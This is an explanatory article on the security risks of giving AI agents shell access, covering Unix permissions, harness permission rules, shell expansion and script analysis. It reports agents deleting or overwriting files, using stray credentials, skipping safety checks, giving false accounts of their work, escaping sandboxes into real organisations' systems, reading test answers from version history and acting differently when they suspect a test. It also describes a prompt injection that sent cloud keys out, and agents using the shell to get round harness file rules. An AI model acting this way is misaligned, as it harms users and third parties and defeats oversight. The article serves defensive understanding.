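# How command-line access shapes the risks of AI agents

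## What a shell is and how an AI agent uses one

A shell is a program that interprets text commands and starts other programs to carry them out. Programmers and system administrators have run computers this way for more than fifty years, and AI agents now do the same. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result each time, until the task ends. Many agents have a tool that will run any command the model writes. An agent can use that one tool to install software, edit files, query a database or send data to another machine, so developers don't have to build a separate tool for each job. This breadth also makes the agent hard to limit, because of how operating systems decide what a program may do.

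### Processes, accounts and permissions

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and shares it among programs. A running program is called a process. To read a disk or open a network connection, a process must make a request to the kernel, called a system call.

The kernel allows or denies these requests based on user accounts. Every account has a number, and every process carries the number of the account it runs under. On Linux, the kernel uses a process's "effective" user and group numbers to determine its permissions on shared resources, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page. Each file has an owner and a set of bits recording who may read, write or execute it. One account, the super-user or root, is exempt from the usual limits on file access.

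Much of this design comes from Unix, an operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie developed at Bell Laboratories. Their 1974 paper, *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, described the shell as a program that splits a typed line into a command name and its arguments, finds a program file of that name and runs it. To run the file, the shell makes a system call, fork, that creates a copy of the shell's process. The copy then replaces its code with the new program's while the original waits. The new process keeps the shell's open files and current directory, and ordinarily runs under the same user account. When it finishes, it returns a small number called the exit code, which by convention is zero for success.

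Each program that the shell starts has a channel for incoming text, called standard input, and another for outgoing text, called standard output. Modern systems add a third, standard error, for error messages. A channel can connect to a keyboard, a file or another program, and the program using it does not need to be told which. A pipe, typed as a vertical bar, connects the output of one program to the input of the next. In `ls | wc -l`, for example, `ls` lists the files in a directory and `wc -l` counts the lines. Ritchie's *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System* names M. D. McIlroy, who proposed pipes, as one of the group that began Unix. A running program also inherits environment variables, which are named pieces of text such as the location of the user's home directory or, often, a secret key for an online service.

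Ritchie and Thompson wrote in 1974 that they had designed the shell to give users "full access to the facilities of the system". They also described narrower programs that an administrator could substitute for it. Users of a secretarial editing system went straight into the text editor at login, and people who logged in to play chess could use only the game. Today's AI agents mostly get the shell itself. Docker's *Shell Tool* documentation warns that its tool gives agents "full access to the system shell".

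### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes its requests to tools, applies permission rules and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to perform an action. For a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a final message.

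When the tool is a shell, the request contains command text. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, explains that the model requests a command and the developer's application runs it. The application also manages the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks. The harness or the operating system therefore has to enforce any limit that must hold regardless of what the model writes.

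Harnesses differ in how long they keep a shell open. Anthropic's bash tool keeps one shell process open across calls, so a change of directory or a new environment variable still applies to the next command. Docker's agent starts a fresh shell for every call. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, runs each command in a separate process, where the working directory can carry over but environment variables do not. In a persistent session, anyone judging a command may need to know what earlier commands did. For example, `rm *.log` deletes the log files in whichever directory the agent last moved to, possibly several calls earlier. A fresh shell leaves less hidden state, but files that earlier commands wrote or changed remain in every case.

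### From a sentence to a deleted file

Suppose a developer, Dana, tells an agent on her own laptop to "delete log files older than 30 days". The harness runs under her account. The model may list the project's folders to find the logs, and then it emits a tool call with this string:

```
find /home/dana/app/logs -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete
```

The program `find` searches a directory and everything beneath it. Here it deletes regular files whose names end in `.log` and whose contents last changed more than 30 days ago. The command differs slightly from Dana's sentence. According to the Linux manual's *find(1)* page, `find` drops fractions of a day when it calculates a file's age, so `+30` matches only files that are at least 31 days old. The order of the words also matters, because if `-delete` came first, `find` would try to delete everything below the starting directory.

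The harness receives the string and applies its rules. It may refuse the command, run it immediately, or show a permission prompt asking Dana to allow or refuse it. Docker's agent shows this prompt by default, and the `--yolo` option turns it off. If the command is allowed, the harness passes the string to a shell. Google's agent does this with `bash -c`, according to Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* page. Bash, the shell in this case, separates the program name from the arguments. The quotation marks keep Bash from expanding `*.log` into a list of file names, which is one of several changes a shell can make to a command before running it. Bash then removes the quotation marks and starts `find` under Dana's account.

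For each matching file, `find` makes a system call in the "unlink" family to remove the file's name from its directory. According to the Linux manual's *unlink(2)* page, the kernel checks whether the process's effective user ID has write access to the directory that holds the file and permission to search the directories along the path. It does not check write permission on the file itself, so a log that Dana had marked read-only would also be deleted. Once the file has no names left and no process has it open, the kernel frees its space for reuse, without first moving the file to a recycle bin.

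A successful run returns an empty output and an exit code of zero, because the `-delete` option switches off the list of names that `find` prints by default. The model can report that it deleted the old logs, but neither it nor Dana has a list of them. Adding `-print` before `-delete` would have produced one, and the manual suggests testing the command with `-print` before deleting anything. If a deletion fails, `find` returns an error message and a nonzero exit code. However, Claude Code treats an exit code of 1 from `find` as a valid result, because a 1 is harmless for some programs, so the model may have to detect the failure from the error message alone.

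Dana or her employer could have stopped or recorded the deletion at six points.

| Point | What is available there | Way to stop the deletion | What a record would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The command string and the conversation so far | A rule in the harness refuses the string | The exact text the model wrote |
| Permission prompt | The command, as a person sees it | Dana refuses | Who approved what, and when |
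| Shell start | The account, directory and environment the shell will get | The harness uses a weaker account, or a sandbox (a boundary outside the model) that shuts out the logs | The authority the command started with |
| Program start | The program and its arguments after the shell's rewriting | The operating system refuses to run `find` | Each program that ran, with its final arguments |
| System call | The path of each file and the account asking | The kernel denies permission | Each file removed |
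| Returned output | Printed text and the exit code | Too late for these files, but the harness can end the loop | The output, which here is empty |

A command's purpose is easiest to see near the top of the table, and its effect is easiest to see near the bottom. The harness has Dana's sentence, but the command's effect can only be predicted there from the command's text. The kernel receives the exact path of every file to be removed, but not the reason for removing it.

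### Ambient authority

When the kernel checked those deletions, the only identity it used was Dana's account. If she had typed the same command herself, it would have made the same system calls under the same user ID, with the same result. The check therefore doesn't distinguish deletions she chose from deletions the model chose, including any it chose because it misunderstood her.

Ambient authority is authority that a program can use simply because of the account it runs under, without naming or presenting a specific permission. Nobody gave `find` specific permission to delete old logs. It could use everything Dana's account can reach, including her photographs and the keys to her employer's servers, which had nothing to do with the request. This works fairly well for a person at a keyboard, because the person who holds the authority also decides how to use it. When Dana uses an agent,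 she still holds the authority, but the model makes many of the decisions.

A harness can mark the processes it starts as coming from an agent. Gemini CLI, for example, sets the environment variable `GEMINI_CLI=1` so that a script can detect that it is running inside the agent. This helps only if the script's author included a check for the variable. The kernel doesn't use environment variables when it checks permissions, and a command can clear the variable before starting another program.

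*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should treat the model as operating systems have long treated users, as an untrusted actor whose every action another component must mediate. In this comparison, the harness corresponds to the kernel. But a harness that gives the model a whole shell mediates only the initial request and leaves the kernel to handle every later one under Dana's name.

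The gap grows when someone else's words reach the model. A web server's log records text that visitors send, so an outsider can plant a line in it telling AI assistants to copy Dana's keys to a certain web address. If the agent opens that log before deleting it, the line joins everything else in the prompt, and the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, in which instructions in material an agent reads redirect it from the user's task. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same prompt. Codex attaches roles to the messages it sends, and Bolin explains that a role indicates how much weight the content should have, with system messages ranking above the user's. But these roles only influence the model and can't force it to follow the ranking. Pirch and colleagues examined the popular agent OpenClaw and three like it, and found that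 all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. By their analysis, security advice in an agent's instructions offers little more protection, because only the model applies it and later text can override it. Once the model has written the planted command, the kernel allows it because Dana's account has permission to read the keys. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

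### Principles from 1975

Designers faced an older form of this problem when people began sharing computers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) observed that an intruder on a shared computer may be an otherwise legitimate user. They set out eight design principles as warnings of where trouble is likely, not as absolute rules. Four apply closely to agents.

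Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives its main benefit as limiting the damage from an accident or error, so the argument for it holds even without an attacker. Dana's command needed to delete files from only one folder, but it could have deleted them from any folder she can write to.

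Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. The kernel does this for deletions by checking each file separately. A harness that inspects the command string checks only once, before the shell has started anything. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The system has no such way when a person and an agent share an account.

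Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permitted things tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas an error in a list of forbidden things lets something through, and ordinary use may never reveal it. Anthropic likewise advises developers to restrict shell commands with an allowlist, which names the commands that may run, because a blocklist misses any command its writer did not anticipate.

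Psychological acceptability requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly, and to match their own picture of what they want to protect. Dana thinks of old logs, but a permission prompt shows her `-mtime +30 -delete`. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to make errors whenever they had to translate between two such descriptions.

They also distinguished preventing mistakes from providing protection. They wrote that a safeguard users can deliberately bypass may be very useful against mistakes but has little value against a systematic attack. An agent can cause both kinds of trouble with the same tool, by misjudging a date or by following a stranger's instructions in a log file. A check that catches most mistakes in a command can still be easy to evade for someone who writes the command to get past it.

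## How one general tool turns small errors into large damage

An agent that misjudges a date and an agent that follows a planted instruction both do damage by giving the shell a command. How much damage they do depends on which programs the shell can start and how the shell and those programs handle mistakes.

### A tool with no fixed list of effects

Most software tools do a known set of things. A tool that reads one file and returns its text may reveal something the agent should not have seen, but it cannot delete the file or post it to a website, so its developer can write down the worst it can do. Nobody can do this for a shell, because a shell can run any program on the machine.

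Some of those programs are just as general as the shell. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs code written in a particular language. The command `python3 -c` runs whatever code follows it on the same line, so an agent can write a new program within a command and run it at once. Other programs are clients for services on other machines. `curl` fetches and sends data over the web, `ssh` opens a shell on another computer, and `psql` sends commands to a database. An agent can also download more programs with package managers such as `pip` and `npm`.

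Pipes and scripts then combine programs in ways that none of their designers listed. Take this line:

```
pg_dump shop | gzip | ssh backup.example.com 'cat > shop.sql.gz'
```

Here `pg_dump` copies the `shop` database, `gzip` compresses the copy, and `ssh` sends it to another machine, where a second shell writes it to a file. Administrators run pipelines like this every night to make backups. With a different host name, the same line sends the customer database to a stranger. `gzip` is a general compression tool, so checking whether it is a safe program doesn't help a harness distinguish the backup from the leak.

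All three programs run under the account that started the shell. If that is Dana's account, `pg_dump` can find the database password in a file in her home directory or in an environment variable, and `ssh` can use her private key. The kernel on her laptop does not control what happens on the database server or the backup machine, which accept the valid password and key and treat the requests as hers. A shell on her laptop can therefore carry authority over systems that her employer keeps elsewhere.

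When a program starts another program, the new one inherits its permissions, and this continues down the chain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program, on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key and changes the user's shell settings. The agent asked only to compile the project, and the build script appears nowhere in the command, but the script runs with the same permissions as the command itself.

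### Shell features that enlarge a mistake

Short shell commands can do a great deal, so a small typing error can do a great deal of damage. One stray space turns `rm *.log` into `rm * .log`, which deletes every ordinary visible file in the directory and then prints an error because it can't find a file called `.log`. The `-r` option makes `rm` delete a directory and everything beneath it, so naming the wrong directory near the top of the tree can delete thousands of files.

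When a command to change directory fails, the next command can delete the wrong files. Someone who types `cd build; rm -rf *` wants to move into the `build` directory and empty it. If that directory doesn't exist, `cd` fails, but the shell still runs the second command, and `rm` empties whichever directory the shell was already in. Using `&&` instead of the semicolon prevents this because the shell then runs `rm` only if `cd` succeeds.

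Overwriting can be as destructive as deleting, and it is harder to spot. The command `sort names.txt > names.txt` erases the contents of the file it appears to sort, because the shell empties the output file before it starts `sort`, which then has nothing to read. The command prints no message, and its exit code is zero. As with Dana's old logs, the agent gets back the same empty result that a harmless command would give.

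Variables can change a command's target without changing its text. Suppose Dana asks her agent to clear out old build files. In one tool call the model stores the location with `BUILD_DIR=/home/dana/app/build`. In the next call it sends:

```
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

In a persistent shell, this does what Dana asked. If each call gets a fresh shell, the variable disappears when the first call ends. Bash treats an unset variable as empty text, so the target becomes `/*`. Bash expands the wildcard to every visible entry at the top of the filesystem and runs `rm` on `/bin`, `/boot`, `/dev`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on. The `-r` option makes `rm` delete directories and their contents, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts.

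On most Linux systems, `rm` refuses by default to delete `/` recursively. This safeguard does not help here, because bash expands the wildcard first and passes `rm` the resulting list of names, not `/` itself.

The kernel blocks `rm` from deleting most of the system's files, because they belong to root. `rm` prints an error for each one and continues. When it reaches `/home/dana`, the kernel allows the deletions because Dana's account owns the files there. `rm` deletes her photographs, her keys and the project, including the hidden folder that holds the project's version history. If a backup drive is attached and her account can write to it, `rm` deletes the backups too.

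A person who reads `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` in a permission prompt sees the same sensible cleanup in both cases. The setting `set -u` makes Bash stop at an unset variable, and writing `${BUILD_DIR:?}` also makes it stop if the variable is empty. Either would have saved Dana's files if the model had included it in the command.

### Why an agent gives a dangerous command

People made these slips long before there were agents, but agents can come to issue a bad command in some new ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions.

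The first cause is overeager behaviour. The agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but does more than the user would approve of, such as using a credential it came across or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The second is an honest mistake about how far an action reaches. The agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. The third is prompt injection, and the last is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models causing this in practice, although it tests each model for misalignment before release.

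Anthropic gives three examples from its internal log of agent misbehaviour. In the first, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches. Git is the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, and a remote branch is a separate line of work stored on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on it. In the second, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal compute cluster. Anyone who holds this secret string can act as that engineer on GitHub, where many companies keep their code. In the third, an agent attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a live production database rather than a test copy.

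Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, but the deleted branches sound at least as much like an honest mistake, since they began with a misread instruction. In a version of the case that Anthropic adapted for publication, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The command would have the same effect whether the agent misunderstood or overreached.

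Other cases from the log show that a vague request or an ordinary error can lead an agent to take a risky action. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. A third retried a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety check. A programmer in a hurry might do any of these things, but in the first case would usually know whose job it was or could ask. A tool that could cancel only the user's own jobs would have kept the agent from deleting someone else's.

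Prompt injection can also arrive through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like ordinary setup instructions, but one step asked the agent to read the file that holds keys for Amazon's cloud services, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The researcher ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys 24 times. Because the employee had entered the prompt, the model received it as the user's own request. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

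### A study of 290 reports

Anthropic's log is one company's selection. Zhong and colleagues provide a wider view, with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues (205), and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

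The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact. They read 100 reports by hand to define these categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its work and refined the definitions as they went.

The damage figures come from the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding reports where the relevant fact was unknown. Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. Agents replaced source files with stubs, emptied files and filled real files with generated data. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the agent's project, into system files, the user's other files or secrets. Such harm is to be expected when an account has access to far more than the task requires.

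In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 21% the agent recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Most users noticed the harm, 83% immediately and 10% later, but 8% remained unaware. There was no full recovery in 40% of the cases, and more than half of those were total losses. Repair took substantial effort in another 29% and was easy in 31%.

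The researchers looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user across all 290 reports. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Role | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Wrong action | 130 | An agent deleted files when the user had asked it to rename them |
| | Instructions not followed | 56 | A rule dropped out of the prompt when the harness shortened a long session |
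| | Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led an agent to leak secrets |
| Harness (218) | Failure of a safeguard | 147 | An agent used `cat` to read a file that its file-reading tool had refused to open |
| | Rigid policy | 130 | Free write access inside a project let an agent overwrite credential files |
| User (105) | Automatic approval | 80 | A user had switched off the prompts |
| | Uninformative prompt | 31 | A prompt showed `python3 setup.py` but not the code inside the script |

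The shell's awkward syntax accounts for only a minority of the 130 wrong actions. More often, the shell correctly carried out a command that the model should not have issued. In 76 cases the model pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it took too broad a scope, as when an agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. Only 27 cases, fewer than a tenth of all the reports, involved incorrect use of a tool, though some of these were very destructive. Malformed quotation marks caused one command to wipe an entire drive. Another agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell replaces an unquoted tilde with the path of that directory.

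The evidence on the shell's breadth is stronger. In 77 reports, more than a quarter of the total, a rule on the harness's own file tools did not hold because the agent could get the same result through the shell. The harness runs its own tools and can check each step, but with a shell it checks only the initial request. Another 52 reports involved filters that checked a command's text but missed its effect, and 41 involved sandboxes that either blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed.

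User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the action had gone ahead under automatic approval, or "YOLO mode". The users knew the risk but accepted it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, a person saw a prompt, but the command it showed gave little idea of what would happen to the files. At least six reports had both problems. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything, and propose a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

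The study has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so readers can't use its numbers to estimate how likely an agent is to delete a home directory on a given day. Claude Code's 97 reports may mean that it is more dangerous than Cursor, that more people use it, or that its users file more public complaints. People are also more likely to write up a wiped drive than a slightly damaged file.

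The sample probably makes users look more alert than they are, because people don't report losses they never notice. Security researchers reported the cases in the study where the victim stayed unaware. The large share of harness failures also calls for caution, because most of the reports are issues on GitHub, where people go to complain about software, and 83 of the 290 describe flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. The study does show that these failures happen across many products and in a limited number of recurring ways.

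Anthropic monitors its own agents and reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions for Claude Mythos 5.1. It said the model took these actions to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. A completion is a single response from the model, and one agent session can contain hundreds. At just under the reported rate, a million completions would include nearly a hundred unwanted actions, counting only those the monitoring caught.

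### Damage to other organisations

The most serious cases of 2026 affected far more than the user's own files. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by reviewing the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

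In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7's task in the test was to attack a fictional company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The model could not reach the fictional target, but it had an internet connection, which it used to find and break into a real website with the same name.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 built a malicious Python package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository that programmers use to install Python software. The model took this to be part of a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan for malware. Axios reports that from there, Claude's code extracted credentials and reached further infrastructure.

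These tests asked the models to hack something, so they are a poor guide to what a coding agent will do when asked to tidy a folder. But the errors were small. One model confused two organisations with the same name, and the other was wrong about whether a public repository was real. Without internet access, neither mistake would have had any effect beyond the transcript. The PyPI case also shows how inherited authority can spread damage to machines unconnected to Anthropic, because each system that installed the package ran its code with whatever access the installing account had.

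None of this fits the fourth of Anthropic's causes very well. The models did their assigned task, but against the wrong targets. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports the company's finding that they did not try to hide what they had done or abandon the task for a wider agenda.

### Whether better models reduce the need for limits

If most of the damage starts with a model's poor judgement, better judgement should reduce it, and there is good evidence that it does. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in which agents worked inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (covered in Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2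 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model released in September.

Security Affairs reports that newer models also did better when Anthropic recreated the July incidents in simulation. The rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to roughly 31–33% with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep the boundaries it is given.

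How low the risk now appears depends on what a test counts. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives agents routine tasks in sandboxes with intentional holes and places something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved there far less often than earlier models had. These rates are far above the 3.1% in the other test, probably because they count reaching outside even when the agent doesn't misuse what it finds. For an owner of confidential files, reaching outside may already be too much, since reading a secret can't be undone. Both tests use scenarios designed to tempt the model, so neither measures the rate in ordinary work.

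Models also often recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a separate set of simulated scenarios. The reviewers judged that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

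The 3.1% figure may be too low if the model behaves well because it suspects someone is watching. The July incidents suggest that the figure could also be too high. Anthropic found that in simulated versions of those incidents, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. A model may be more reckless in an environment it treats as simulated than it would be in real use. Anthropic is cautious about how far those results generalise, but still calls the newer models' rates of harmful behaviour concerning.

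Even if the true rate has fallen twelvefold, total harm may not have fallen. Expected harm is roughly the number of actions agents take, multiplied by the chance that an action goes wrong and by the damage when it does. Better models lower that chance, but they also lead people to use agents for more work and give them more access. Anthropic reports that its own staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea the company would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. If a company responds to safer models by letting them run twelve times as many tasks on equally valuable systems, its expected harm is unchanged.

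Anthropic says weaker models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors, while more capable ones are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. A shell gives a capable model a very large number of routes to try.

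Some failures do not depend on the model's judgement. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness had dropped the user's instruction from the prompt when it compacted a long session. The researchers note that a better model alone cannot solve this, because the rule is no longer in the prompt. Similarly, in the case of the employee with the pasted prompt, the model did what its user appeared to want. The keys would have been safe only if the agent had been unable to read the file or send its contents out.

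## Judging a command from its text before it runs

Before a command runs, a harness can only predict its effect from the text. Most coding agents do this with rules their users write, and researchers have built more elaborate checkers that give each command a risk score.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

An allow rule lets a matching command run without a permission prompt, an ask rule makes the harness show one, and a deny rule blocks the command. In Claude Code, an asterisk in a rule stands for any text. `Bash(git log *)` covers `git log` with any options, while `Bash(git *)` covers every git command, including those that delete branches. The space before the asterisk limits `Bash(ls *)` to `ls`, whereas `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program.

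When a command matches several rules, products differ in which one they apply. Suppose Dana allows all git commands but adds an ask rule for `git push`, which sends her changes to a shared server. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so it prompts her before each push. Docker's agent applies allow rules before ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions* page, so it pushes without asking. Codex uses its rules to decide which commands may run outside its sandbox. It applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, so it would also prompt her.

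One line can also hold several commands. Claude Code splits a line at operators such as `&&`, `;` and `|`, and skips the approval prompt only if its rules allow every part. A deny rule applies if any part matches. Codex splits a line only when it consists of plain words joined by such operators. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection, Codex treats the whole script as one call to Bash, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't match a `git add` inside it. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Both approaches follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

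This caution makes repeated tasks less convenient. Claude Code lets `find` search without asking for approval, but it asks when the command includes `-delete`. Dana can't save an exception that covers only her log cleanup command, because Claude Code would treat the asterisk in `*.log` as a wildcard in the rule. She has to approve the command every time or write a hook, a program that inspects tool calls before they run.

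Rules about a program's arguments are especially fragile. Anthropic describes a rule meant to let `curl` fetch pages only from `http://github.com/`. The rule doesn't match if the address uses `https` or if an option comes before the address. A missed match in this allow rule only causes an unnecessary prompt, but in a deny rule it would let the command through. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

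### How a shell rewrites a line

A rule applies to the text that the model wrote, but the shell rewrites that text before it starts a program. Suppose an agent wants to copy some files into a folder named after the current year:

```
cp $SRC/*.txt "backup $(date +%Y)"
```

The variable `SRC` contains `drafts`, and the `drafts` folder holds `a.txt` and `b.txt`. Bash processes the line in this order:

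| Stage | What Bash does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Splits the text into words and finds quotation marks and special characters | `cp`, `$SRC/*.txt`, `"backup $(date +%Y)"` |
| Variables and substitutions | Inserts the value of `SRC`, runs `date` and inserts its output | `cp`, `drafts/*.txt`, `"backup 2026"` |
| Word splitting | Splits unquoted results wherever they contain spaces | No change here |
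| Wildcard expansion | Replaces the pattern with the names of matching files | `cp`, `drafts/a.txt`, `drafts/b.txt`, `"backup 2026"` |
| Quote removal | Removes the quotation marks but keeps the words they held together | `cp`, `drafts/a.txt`, `drafts/b.txt`, `backup 2026` |
| Execution | Finds the program `cp` and starts it with three arguments | `cp` copies two files |

GNU's *Shell Expansions*, a page of the Bash manual, adds an earlier step called brace expansion, which turns `{a,b}.txt` into `a.txt b.txt`.

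The two file names that `cp` receives don't appear in the original line. They depend on the value of a variable and the contents of a folder, and either can change between the check and the run. If `SRC` contained `my drafts`, Bash would split the path into two arguments, `my` and `drafts/*.txt`, and `cp` would look for a file called `my`. The line also starts two programs, because Bash must run `date` to work out the arguments for `cp`. Even the program's name can come from a variable, as in `$EDITOR notes.txt`, which opens a file in the user's chosen text editor.

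A harness could try to perform these steps itself before applying its rules. It would need the shell's current variables and the state of the filesystem, and it would have to expand the line exactly as the shell does. But shells differ, so a checker that accurately models one can still mispredict what another will do. In *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, Greenberg and Blatt (2019) counted 87 places where the official standard for shells leaves relevant behaviour unspecified or undefined. They ran 418 of the standard's own tests on five widely used shells, and each shell failed between 4 and 35 of them.

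A safety check could instead examine commands while the script is running, since variables and substitutions often can't be resolved without the current state of the shell and filesystem. *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, by Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, describes a compiler that works while the script is running for the same reason, though its purpose is to make scripts faster. The drawback for a safety check is that earlier parts of the script would already have taken effect.

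### Code that is not in the command

Knowing every argument would still not reveal code held in files, like the malicious build script that `cargo build` started. Programmers often ask agents to run their tests with `npm test`, which runs whatever a project file lists under `test`. The agent may have just written some of that code, and the command's text would be the same even if the code deleted a database.

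A checker could read those files too, but no general procedure can determine what every program will do. Suppose a script runs a program that doesn't touch a certain file, then deletes that file. The script deletes the file only if the program finishes, so a checker that could always predict the deletion could also tell whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.

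Turing's result rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that answers correctly for many programs and returns "unknown" for the rest. In practice, a checker also lacks information that can't be deduced from the program's text, such as what a web server will send back when a test downloads a file.

### What analysis can still establish

Greenberg and Blatt wrote down the shell's rules precisely enough for a computer to run them. Their program, Smoosh, can act as a real shell or work through a script in a simulated environment, showing each expansion as it happens. The simulation tracks the names of files and folders but not their contents, and it can't run external programs such as `rm`. It can show what a shell would pass to `rm`, but someone has to specify separately what `rm` does.

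A later system, SaSh, adds this knowledge through short descriptions of common commands, which Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues wrote by hand in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. The description of `rm`, for example, records that the named paths no longer exist if the command succeeds. SaSh then works through a script with symbols in place of unknown values, follows the different ways the script could run, and uses a logic solver to look for harmful outcomes.

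The researchers tested SaSh on a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a video game store. The updater stored its folder's location in a variable and later deleted everything inside that folder. If a `cd` command failed, the variable stayed empty and the updater deleted the user's files, as with Dana's unset `BUILD_DIR`. The two lines responsible were 342 lines apart, with 83 branching points between them. SaSh found the bug in 4.8 seconds by following the case in which `cd` fails.

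In a wider test on 61 scripts with 116 known bugs, SaSh found 115, including 97 within one second, and raised no false alarms about the repaired versions. ShellCheck, a popular tool that looks for risky patterns in a script's text, found 42. When the researchers rewrote the scripts containing those 42 bugs to look different but do the same thing, ShellCheck found none of the bugs and SaSh found all of them. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, compares two repairs of the Steam script that differ by one character. The safe repair deletes files only if the folder is not the top of the filesystem, and the disastrous one deletes them only if it is. ShellCheck doesn't distinguish between them.

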